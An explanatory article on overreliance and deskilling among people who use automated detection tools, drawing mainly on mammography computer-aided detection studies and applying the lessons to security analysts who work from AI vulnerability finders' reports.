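# Deskilling and overreliance among security analysts who use AI vulnerability finders

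## How readers and analysts work with detection tools

Overreliance and deskilling are two possible harms of working with an automated detection tool. A person overrelies on a tool when they accept its findings, or its lack of findings, where their own examination would have given a better answer. A person is deskilled when using the tool leaves them worse at working without it than they were before. Most of the research on both comes from medicine, where radiologists have read X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas since the late 1990s. The same concerns now apply to software security, where analysts who once searched for flaws unaided increasingly start from the reports of AI vulnerability finders. These tools, which usually run on large language models, examine software and report suspected security flaws. No tool reports every flaw, so it matters whether analysts still catch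 the ones it misses.

From here on, "reader" means a clinician who interprets medical images, usually a radiologist, and "analyst" means a person who looks for or confirms security flaws in software. Analysts include code auditors, who read source code, and reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without the source code.

### What goes in, what comes out, what is left

A reader in a breast screening programme looks at a woman's X-ray images (mammograms) and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software uses pattern-recognition algorithms to place marks, or prompts, on a digitised copy of the images where there might be cancer. The reader sees both the originals and the marked copy. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, split the reader's job into noticing a suspicious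 feature and classifying it as probable cancer or not. CAD helps with the noticing, mainly by guarding against lapses of attention, and the reader still does the classifying. A US Food and Drug Administration rule, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), makes a similar distinction. It defines CAD as a device that directs the clinician's attention to parts of an image, and its intended use excludes replacing the radiologist's review, sorting cases by urgency and recommending a diagnosis.

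Most computer-aided detection (CAD) marks are wrong, so readers who use CAD spend much of their work dismissing them. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* used a sample of 315 cancers and 861 normal cases. At least one prompt appeared on 64% of all cases in that sample, whereas fewer than 1% of women in a real screening programme have cancer.

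Readers can also consult the marks at different times. The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), distinguishes second-reader use, where the clinician finishes an ordinary reading before seeing the marks, from concurrent use, where the marks are available throughout. In principle, second-reader use better protects the reader's own judgement. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers always keep to this order, because often nothing in the working set-up forces them to.

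Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes an AI vulnerability finder that lets a customer connect up to eight code repositories. The system drafts a threat model, which describes how the software runs, who can reach it and which risks its owner has accepted. The customer can correct this draft before the system searches the code. In a related plugin, documented in Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, independent copies of the model, called verifier agents, check every suspected flaw before it enters the report. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes nearly the same steps, but its tool also tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment where possible.

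Each finding gives the flaw's location in the code, a severity rating, an explanation of how an attacker would reach the flaw, supporting evidence and a suggested fix. The analyst has to judge whether the finding is correct, and then fix the flaw, accept the risk, or dismiss the finding as a duplicate or a false positive. Claude Security does not report a dismissed finding again in later scans, even if the analyst was wrong to dismiss it.

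The analyst's other job is to look for problems the report leaves out. The absence of a finding in part of the code is hard to interpret because the scan may not have reached that part, it may have searched there and found nothing, or a verifier agent may have rejected a correct suspicion. The plugin's report states which areas the scan examined, but Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can produce different findings. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a think-tank briefing on an early version of Anthropic's tool, lists system configuration, authentication processes, infrastructure and user behaviour as sources of security failure that lie outside the code, where a source-code scanner cannot observe them.

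From here on, a "flagged" flaw is a real flaw that the tool reported, and an "unflagged" flaw is a real one that it didn't. Results vary between scans, so each label applies only to a particular run.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false positives

Counts from a British trial show how the standard measures work. Fifty readers each judged 60 cancer cases and 120 normal cases, once with CAD and once without. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, reanalysed the results. These are the decisions that the readers made without CAD:

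| | Reader recalled the patient | Reader did not recall | Total decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 2,253 | 741 | 2,994 |
| No cancer | 1,099 | 4,894 | 5,993 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers detect (2,253 of 2,994, or 75%). Specificity is the share of cases without disease that they do not recall (4,894 of 5,993, or 82%). The other 1,099 cases without disease, which they did recall, are false positives. A tool's sensitivity and false positives are counted the same way from its marks.

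For code, sensitivity is the share of real flaws that someone finds. It is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a large piece of real software contains. Researchers therefore often add flaws on purpose (seeded flaws), so that they know what there is to find.

Specificity carries over less well to vulnerability finders because code has no obvious unit to count as a case. In breast cancer screening, each woman is a case, and she either has cancer or doesn't. An evaluator of a vulnerability finder could count files, functions or lines, but nearly all lines are sound, so almost any tool would score close to 100%. Radiology has a similar problem when one image can hold several marks, and the FDA guidance describes a curve that plots sensitivity against the number of false positive marks per image set. For a vulnerability finder, the natural counterparts would be the number of wrong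 reports per scan or the share of reports that are wrong.

### Overreliance, deskilling and skill never acquired

Relying on a tool is often sensible. It becomes overreliance only when the person's own examination would have done better. Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. Overreliance occurs while the tool is in use, so an analyst who skims a module because the scan reported nothing there may still search it well without a scan.

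Deskilling is a lasting decline in what a person can do without the tool, caused by working with it. It is measured by unaided performance, or how well the person does with the tool off. A person may also never acquire the skill, because the tool did the work through which they would have learned it. Medical writers call this never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits both terms to the physicians Berzin and Topol, along with "mis-skilling", which means learning bad habits from a tool's errors.

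Never-skilling can affect veterans as well as trainees, so career stage alone does not separate it from deskilling. According to the same paper, expertise is uneven, and an experienced clinician can meet a condition that they never learned to recognise. Likewise, an analyst with ten years' experience of memory-corruption bugs may be a beginner at cryptographic flaws.

One test can't tell the three apart. Suppose that three analysts have worked with the same tool for a year, and each now finds 30% of the unflagged flaws while using it. Their histories might look like this (the figures are invented):

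| Share of unflagged flaws found | Before the year, tool off | After the year, tool on | After the year, tool off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who overrelies | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Analyst who has lost skill | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Analyst who never learned | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An experiment at the end of the year that compares performance with and without the tool would identify only the analyst who overrelies. It would miss the analyst who has lost skill, because that analyst's unaided rate has fallen to match the aided one. Comparing unaided performance before and after the year would detect the lost skill but miss the other two problems. Nothing changes in the bottom row, so detecting that loss would require a comparable analyst who spent the year learning without the tool and now finds, say, 50%. Real people can combine the three problems, which makes a single measurement even harder to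 interpret.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, also treats automation bias and loss of unassisted skill as separate questions. It found several experiments on automation bias, in which clinicians worked with the tool's output in front of them. It found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, of colonoscopies that doctors performed without the tool.

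Outside medicine, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. For those who asked, predictions based on their AI-assisted scores overestimated how well they would later do alone. They also did worse once the help was gone. Because participants chose whether to ask, some of that difference may reflect the kind of people who ask for help. Participants were also still learning the skill, so the result is more relevant to people failing to learn than to experts losing skills they already had.

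*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several trials with conflicting results on how AI assistance affects learning. Shen and Tamkin found that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz. But Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In both trials, participants who used the AI to understand the material tended to do better than those who had it produce the answer. This suggests that how people use the AI affects how much they learn, but it doesn't establish cause, because participants chose their own way of working. Neither result is enough to predict how a year of using a vulnerability finder would affect a senior auditor's skills.

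### Joint sensitivity

How well the analyst and the tool do together depends on three numbers. Let *c* be the share of all flaws that the tool flags, *k* the share of flagged flaws that the analyst confirms as real, and *u* the share of unflagged flaws that the analyst finds by searching. Their joint sensitivity is then

*ck* + (1 − *c*)*u*

Strigini and colleagues published the same relation for CAD, written in terms of missed cancers. To see what the tool changed, one also needs the analyst's unaided rates on the same two groups of flaws: *a* on those that the tool flags, and *b* on those that it doesn't. Unaided sensitivity is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*, and subtracting it from the joint figure gives the change:

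*c*(*k* − *a*) − (1 − *c*)(*b* − *u*)

The first term is the gain on flagged flaws and the second is the loss on unflagged ones.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a tool flags 80 of them (*c* = 0.8). Without the tool, an analyst finds 70% of those 80 (*a* = 0.7) and 50% of the other 20 (*b* = 0.5), for a total of 56 + 10 = 66 flaws. With the tool, the analyst confirms 95% of the flagged flaws (*k* = 0.95) but finds only 30% of the rest (*u* = 0.3), for a total of 76 + 6 = 82. Joint sensitivity rises from 66% to 82%, while detection of unflagged flaws falls from 50% to 30%.

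The total would look good almost regardless of what the analyst did with the remaining 20 flaws. If the analyst stopped searching altogether, so that *u* = 0, joint sensitivity would still be 76%, ten points higher than when the analyst works alone. Anyone who tracks only the total would therefore see a real improvement but could miss that the analyst had stopped searching independently.

There would be no loss if the analyst searched exactly as before and only then added the tool's findings. In that case, *u* would equal *b*, and only the first term would remain. Strigini and colleagues started with a model of this kind for CAD, but they saw no assurance that a reader performs the same with the tool as without it. They replaced it with the more general equation, which allows the tool to influence the reader in any way.

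They also warned that improving a tool may make its users less attentive. If a better version flags 90% of the flaws, *k* stays at 0.95, and the analyst now finds only 10% of the unflagged ones, joint sensitivity goes up again, to 86.5%.

*b* should also come from the same flaws as *u*, because what a tool misses is often hard for people to find as well. Comparing the analyst's 30% on unflagged flaws with the overall unaided figure of 66% would suggest a drop of 36 points, but the real drop is 20. In the British CAD trial, readers working without CAD recalled 86.0% of the cancers that CAD marked correctly and only 42.9% of those it missed.

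The same trial provides real values for the whole formula. CAD correctly marked about 75% of the cancers. Readers recalled 87.6% of these with CAD and 86.0% without it. For the cancers CAD missed, they recalled 40.6% with CAD and 42.9% without it. Overall sensitivity was 75.8% with CAD and 75.3% without it. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the figures do not show that CAD harmed the readers' performance. Such harm would have been hard to detect, because CAD had missed only about 15 of the 60 cancers. Alberdi and colleagues judged that the trial included too few missed cancers, especially ones without any prompt, for firm estimates, and ran a further experiment with more of them.

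## What CAD did to mammography in routine practice

The British trial included only 60 cancers. Routine screening in the United States later provided data on thousands, because most American screening used CAD within about ten years and regional registries could link each mammogram to any cancer diagnosed afterwards.

### Approval, payment and adoption

The Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015) that American radiologists used it on less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for readings with CAD. By 2008 radiologists used CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at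 more than $400 million a year, with Medicare paying about $7 per examination and many private insurers more than $20.

Joshua Fenton, a physician who led two of the field studies described below, attributed the rapid uptake partly to Medicare's payments. His other reason, given in the AuntMinnie radiology news report *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, was that radiologists had a legitimate fear of missing cancers.

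The early results were encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study from 2000 in which readers had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have prevented 77% of those misses. That estimate assumes that readers pick out the correct marks from many wrong ones and act on them. Freer and Ulissey's 2001 study of nearly 13,000 women was closer to real use. Readers judged each mammogram first without CAD, then again after seeing its marks. They found 41 of 49 cancers without CAD, and the marks led them to the other eight, a gain of 19.5%. The share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

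### Field studies of American screening

Fenton and colleagues published their first field study in 2007, using records from 1998 to 2002 at 43 screening facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare the same facilities before and after. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but with only 156 cancers from the period with CAD, the increase was not statistically significant.

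Almost all women who attend screening are free of cancer, so the three-point fall in specificity meant about 30 more false positives for every 1,000 mammograms. Over the same period, the number of cancers found went from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000.

The mix of cancers detected changed more than the total number. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form confined to the milk ducts, rose by 34%, while detection of invasive cancer fell by 12%. Levman (2013) counted this shift in CAD's favour in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, because women whose cancer is found at the DCIS stage have a better outlook. However, neither change was statistically significant on its own. DCIS also tends to progress slowly, so finding more of it may prevent few deaths.

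Fenton and colleagues then repeated the study in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), using more than 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which had adopted CAD. They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct reading are the number of correct readings divided by the number of wrong ones, and a ratio below 1 means that the odds were lower with CAD. The ratio for specificity was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.89), which would lower a facility's specificity from 90% to about 88.7%. The ratio for sensitivity was 1.06 (0.84 to 1.33), so even with this many mammograms the data were compatible with either a modest loss or a modest gain. For invasive cancer alone, the sensitivity ratio was 0.96, again with a wide interval.

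MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) describes two limitations the researchers acknowledged. All the mammograms were on film, which a clinic had to digitise before CAD could analyse it, and digitising can add noise. The researchers also assumed that once a facility had CAD, its readers used it on every mammogram.

Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when CAD was no longer new. The 271 radiologists in the study read 495,818 examinations with CAD and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, which was not a statistically significant difference, and specificity was almost identical. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way, though slightly more of those found with CAD were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS). The results did not change when the researchers excluded each radiologist's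 first year with CAD, in case they were still learning to use it.

This study did not find the drop in specificity that Fenton and colleagues had found twice. The extra false positives may therefore have been limited to the film era, or to readers who had not yet learned which marks to ignore. The lack of a clear gain in sensitivity is more consistent across studies.

### The same radiologists with and without CAD

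A comparison between clinics can be biased if the better radiologists happen to work at the clinics without CAD. Lehman and colleagues had no data on experience to correct for this, so they separately analyzed the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD. They compared each radiologist's performance with CAD to the same radiologist's performance without it, which removes any stable difference in skill between people.

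| | Sensitivity with CAD | Sensitivity without CAD | Specificity with CAD | Specificity without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| The 107 who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% | 89.6% |

These radiologists' odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD as without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). If CAD caused the difference, it made them worse at their main task while they used it.

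CAD may not have caused all of the difference. No mammogram was read both with and without CAD, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledged that radiologists may have used CAD preferentially on the harder cases. Many of the 107 radiologists worked at some sites with CAD and others without, so the sites' patients and working conditions could also have differed. The adjustments listed for this analysis include the woman's age, ethnicity and time since her last mammogram, but not the year of the examination, which the main analysis took into account.

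The result also rests on a small number of missed cancers. These radiologists typically used CAD for 93% of their examinations, and only 45,990 of their readings were unaided. At the study's overall rate of about five cancers per 1,000 examinations, those readings would have included roughly 230 cancers, and the radiologists would have missed about 24 of them. A few more misses would have made the difference statistically insignificant. Lehman and colleagues advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

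Another possibility is that the radiologists recalled fewer women when they had CAD. Their specificity was about a percentage point higher with it, and a stricter standard for recall lowers sensitivity even if the radiologist notices just as much. To separate the two effects, Lehman and colleagues estimated accuracy across a range of recall standards for the 135 radiologists who had read at least one cancer case. Accuracy was still lower with CAD, at 0.84 against 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A stricter standard is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although this analysis was not limited to comparing each radiologist's own results with and without CAD.

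If the loss is real, it looks more like overreliance than deskilling, because the same radiologists did better without CAD. But the published results do not separate unaided readings made before a radiologist started using CAD from those made after years of use, so they cannot rule out lost skill.

Lehman and colleagues suspected that readers were missing cancers that CAD had failed to mark. None of these field studies reported results separately for marked and unmarked cancers, so testing this requires experiments that measure how readers do on the unmarked ones.

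### The case for CAD

Defenders of CAD argued that the field studies could not have detected its benefit. Robert Nishikawa, an imaging researcher at the University of Chicago, told a conference in 2011 that most CAD studies were invalid (AuntMinnie, 2011). He objected mainly to comparing the number of cancers found before and after a clinic adopts CAD.

His example assumes that 100 new cancers appear each year, that readers miss 20 of them without CAD and 10 with it, and that they always find a missed cancer the following year.

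| | New cancers | Left over from last year | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 100 | 20 | 80 + 20 = 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 90 + 20 = 110 | 10 |
| Each later year with CAD | 100 | 10 | 90 + 10 = 100 | 10 |

CAD halves the number of missed cancers, but after one year the number found returns to 100. The benefit is that ten women a year learn of their cancer a year sooner. A study comparing several years before CAD with several years after it would find almost no change in the number of cancers found, however well CAD worked. Nishikawa recommended looking at the size and stage of the cancers instead.

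This explains why we can conclude little from a flat detection rate, but Fenton and colleagues also measured sensitivity. Levman argued that their method understated gains in sensitivity too. Fenton's team counted a cancer as missed only if it was diagnosed within a year of a normal mammogram, so if readers overlooked a cancer and found it at a later screening, the earlier normal reading could count as correct.

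In Levman's example, a clinic finds 800 cancers a year and learns of another 200 in women whose mammograms it had called normal, so its measured sensitivity is 80%. CAD then finds 100 more that would otherwise have gone unfound until a later screening, and measured sensitivity becomes 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. But those 100 cancers were there before CAD too, and nobody counted them. Including them puts the clinic's earlier sensitivity at 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%. The real gain is therefore about nine points, but a study comparing the measured figures would report a gain of less than two.

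The arithmetic is correct, but this error can only make a helpful tool look less helpful, not harmful, because adding newly found cancers to both the top and the bottom of the fraction always raises it. The error could explain why Fenton and colleagues saw so little improvement, but not why Lehman's 107 radiologists had lower sensitivity with CAD. Levman also suggested that it might explain why facilities without CAD had higher sensitivity in one comparison in the 2011 study, but the example does not support that.

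Fenton and colleagues had checked the outcomes that Nishikawa recommended in their 2011 study, and found that invasive cancers were no smaller and no less advanced with CAD than without it. This finding is harder for CAD's defenders to dismiss than the detection rates, though the facilities still chose for themselves whether to adopt CAD.

Nishikawa preferred studies like Freer and Ulissey's, in which the reader records a judgement before and after seeing the CAD marks. Across seven of them, CAD raised sensitivity by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4% relative to the reader's first judgement. The share of recalled women who had cancer hardly changed, from 5.0% before the marks to 4.9% after. On these figures, CAD helps a little but leads to more recalls.

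Nishikawa himself pointed out that readers in these studies may give the mammogram only a cursory first look because they know the marks are coming, a weakness that matters particularly for overreliance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader would find 75 of 100 cancers in a clinic without CAD, finds 70 when expecting the marks, and reaches 76 after seeing them. The study would report six extra cancers, although CAD had added only one. The bias can also run the other way, since readers in a published study may search unusually hard so that the software doesn't outperform them. Nishikawa saw no way to tell from the literature which bias was present. One remedy he praised was withholding the marks in a small fraction of cases, so that readers could not count on them.

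The sequential studies measure what CAD's marks add to a reading that someone has just made, whereas the field studies measure what happened to screening in clinics that used CAD. Only the field studies would detect a general decline in how carefully people search, but they are also more likely to be confounded by other differences between clinics.

### Modern AI reading

CAD looked better as a replacement for a second human reader, which is standard in several European programmes. The systematic review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a British trial by Gilbert and colleagues, published in 2008, with results for 28,204 women. One reader with CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers found 7.06. The recall rate was 3.9% with CAD and 3.4% with two readers. All the readers had at least six years' experience, so the result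 may not extend to novices.

MASAI, a large Swedish trial of modern AI, also used double reading as its comparison, randomly assigning 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also highlighted suspicious findings, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*. Old CAD only highlighted findings and did not determine how many radiologists read each mammogram.

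*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection and workload figures in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

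| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% reduction in interval cancers was not, with a confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

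Interval cancers are the more informative outcome here, because finding more cancers at screening raises measured sensitivity even if some of them would never have harmed anyone. From the rates in the table, about two thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from these additional cancers and the rest from fewer interval cancers. According to the position paper, harmless cancers are unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. In the older American studies, by contrast, any increase with CAD was mostly in DCIS.

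Part of the reason for the better result is probably that the software is more accurate. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic view of old CAD, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer they found. Modern systems can outperform a human reader on some measures without any help. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), an evaluation of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. (Both sensitivities look low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the mammogram.)

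### What still applies to better software

MASAI shows that software can raise sensitivity in a real screening programme without adding false positives. The poor results of the American field studies therefore reflect the CAD of their time, and how clinics used it, more than computer assistance in general.

Good results on stored images are still an imperfect guide to live use. Old CAD performed well on selected mammograms before its results in clinics proved disappointing. When researchers connected Google's system to 12 working screening sites, the incoming images differed so much from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold for marking a mammogram as suspicious.

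Nishikawa's point about leftover cancers also applies to MASAI, which covered a single screening round. Better detection in that round also picks up cancers that earlier rounds missed. Under his model, some of the 29% increase in cancers found would disappear in later rounds, even if the AI continued to find cancers earlier. AJMC (2026) also notes that less experienced radiologists might get different results, and that the AI's influence on screening could change over time. A single round cannot show how years of AI support affect a radiologist's own ability.

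Better software may also improve mostly on cancers that people already find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a 2026 study of Norwegian mammograms, compared an older and a newer version of a commercial system. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. The figure stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which had got past the human readers. Some interval cancers are not visible at the time of screening, so no software could reach 100% on them.

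MASAI compared two complete ways of organising screening, so its results combine the effects of the software, the allocation of second readers and any change in how radiologists searched. Radiologists might have looked less carefully at examinations with low scores while the AI's detections more than made up for it. The interval cancer result limits how much harm this could have done overall, but it cannot show whether it happened.

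Some programmes avoid the problem by hiding the AI's output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their initial search. The AI acted as a third reader and could send a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement outperformed conventional reading.

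## How missing and wrong marks change a radiologist's reading

To test whether readers overlook cancers that a tool fails to mark, researchers must first identify those cancers, then compare how often readers recall them with and without the tool's output. Several groups have done this, first with CAD and more recently with modern AI. In each experiment, readers recalled fewer of these cancers when they had the tool. The size of the drop varied widely, and the largest drops came from the experiments with the weakest designs.

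### Cancers without a mark

The British CAD trial included too few cancers that CAD had missed to show much about how such misses affect readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled a set with more of them for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Of its 60 cases, 30 had cancer. CAD had marked 10 of these cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong places on 11, and put no marks on nine. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial judged the set with CAD and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with the 76% that readers with CAD had recalled in the trial.

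The researchers had planned to stop there, since they only wanted to know how often readers fail when CAD fails. But the readers found so few of the cancers that the cancers might have been hard to see even without CAD. To check, the researchers gave the same cases, without CAD, to 19 other readers with similar experience.

| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
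|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The low score is partly explained by how hard the cancers were to find, since the readers without CAD also missed many of them. Six senior readers reviewed every cancer, knowing where it was, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six left out, readers using CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

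Whether CAD caused the remaining gap is less certain. The researchers thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with CAD also did worse on the correctly marked cancers, where CAD should have helped them. Their odds of recalling these cancers were about half those of the other group, compared with about a third for the unmarked cancers, though the difference for marked cancers was not statistically significant. They also recalled slightly fewer women without cancer. Some of the gap may therefore exist only because the readers with CAD were stricter about whom to recall.

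In 2006 Stephen Taplin and colleagues published an experiment that avoided this weakness by having the same radiologists read the mammograms with and without CAD. According to Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms each way, in sessions six months apart. A third of the women had developed breast cancer within a year of the mammogram, a third in the year after that, and a third had stayed free of it.

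For cancers diagnosed within a year, overall sensitivity hardly changed, at 63.2% without CAD and 62.0% with it. It also changed little for the cancers that CAD had marked (82.7% and 83.1%), but fell from 37.4% to 30.1% for the unmarked ones. Radiologists using CAD therefore missed about a fifth of the unmarked cancers they would otherwise have recalled, though this barely changed their overall sensitivity. Cancers diagnosed in the second year followed a similar pattern, and in both groups the effect of CAD differed significantly between marked and unmarked cancers. Taplin thought the radiologists may have deferred to CAD over their own interpretation.

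### Why an unmarked image is reassuring

Readers have good reason to take a missing mark seriously. Old CAD marked so many images without cancer that a mark meant little, whereas an image with no marks at all was less common. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 women attend screening and eight of them have cancer:

| | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
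| At least one mark | 7 | 692 | 1.0% |
| No marks | 1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| All women | 8 | 992 | 0.8% |

A mark raises the chance of cancer only from 0.8% to 1.0%, but the absence of marks cuts it by more than half. Alberdi and colleagues also argued, without the arithmetic, that in many instances a missing mark may be more informative to the reader than a mark. The absence of marks is stronger evidence against cancer when the tool is more accurate. If the tool left 600 of the 992 women without cancer unmarked and still missed only one cancer, an unmarked image would carry a risk of about 0.17%.

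The reasoning goes wrong when the tool misses more than the reader expects. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial had contained one or two unmarked cancers, alongside six to eleven unmarked cases without cancer. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases had cancer. The researchers deliberately kept this from the readers, and some readers did not notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

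Relying on missing marks also had a benefit. On unmarked cases without cancer, readers with CAD were right 94% of the time, against 88% for readers without it, a statistically significant difference. If those rates held for the 1,000 women in the example, the six-point gain would spare 18 of the 300 unmarked women an unnecessary recall, while the 25-point loss on the one unmarked cancer would add an average of 0.25 missed cancers. This works out to one more missed cancer for every 72 unnecessary recalls avoided. The gain would be smaller in real screening, because readers there recall only a few percent of women. Even if relying on missing marks is defensible across all 1,000 women, a reader overrelies on the tool when doing so makes them miss a cancer they would otherwise have found.

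A missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer in two ways. The reader may stop searching early and never notice the cancer, or may notice something ambiguous, see that CAD has not marked it, and decide that it is probably harmless. Alberdi and colleagues thought it likely that readers sometimes stopped early, and had reason to believe that they sometimes reinterpreted what they had seen. A rule that makes readers examine the whole image might help those who stop early, but it would not help a reader who has looked at the cancer and dismissed it. An analyst could likewise skip a module that the scan reported as clean, or read it, see a doubtful bounds check and let it pass because the tool had not flagged it.

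Some evidence suggests that CAD changes how readers interpret what they see, although its designers meant it only to help with noticing. In the British trial, readers who had been unsure about a case without cancer tended to move towards not recalling it once they had CAD. In a later analysis by Alberdi of individual lesions, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a CAD mark made readers more likely to pick out a lesion, as intended, but also to consider it suspicious. The absence of a mark could therefore plausibly make readers less suspicious.

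In the same analysis, readers made 13.5% of recalls because of a lesion other than the cancer. Experiments that count every recalled cancer case as a detection therefore overstate how many cancers readers found, with or without the tool.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their rating of the mammogram, they gave various reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

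### Which readers CAD helped and which it hindered

An average effect near zero can hide gains for some readers and losses for others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the British trial to look for this. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured a reader's ability as unaided sensitivity plus unaided specificity minus 1, so a reader who recalled cases at random would score 0 and one who made no mistakes would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

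The researchers then fitted two statistical models that predict, from the difficulty of the cancer and the ability of the reader, how likely that reader is to recall that cancer. One model used the readings with CAD and the other the readings without it, and the difference between their predictions is the estimated effect of CAD. It was positive for weaker readers on easier cancers and negative for the best readers on harder ones. Guided by this pattern, the researchers split the readers and the cancers into groups and checked the raw results:

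| Group | Change in sensitivity with CAD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 44 less able readers, on the 45 easier cancers | +1.6 points | +0.3 to +2.8 |
| The 6 most able readers, on the 15 harder cancers | −14.5 points | −25.7 to −3.4 |

Without CAD, the six best readers had recalled 40% of the harder cancers and the other 44 readers had recalled 29%. With CAD, the best readers' rate fell by 14.5 points to about 26%, so CAD seems to have erased their whole advantage on these cancers. CAD had correctly marked only four of the 15 harder cancers.

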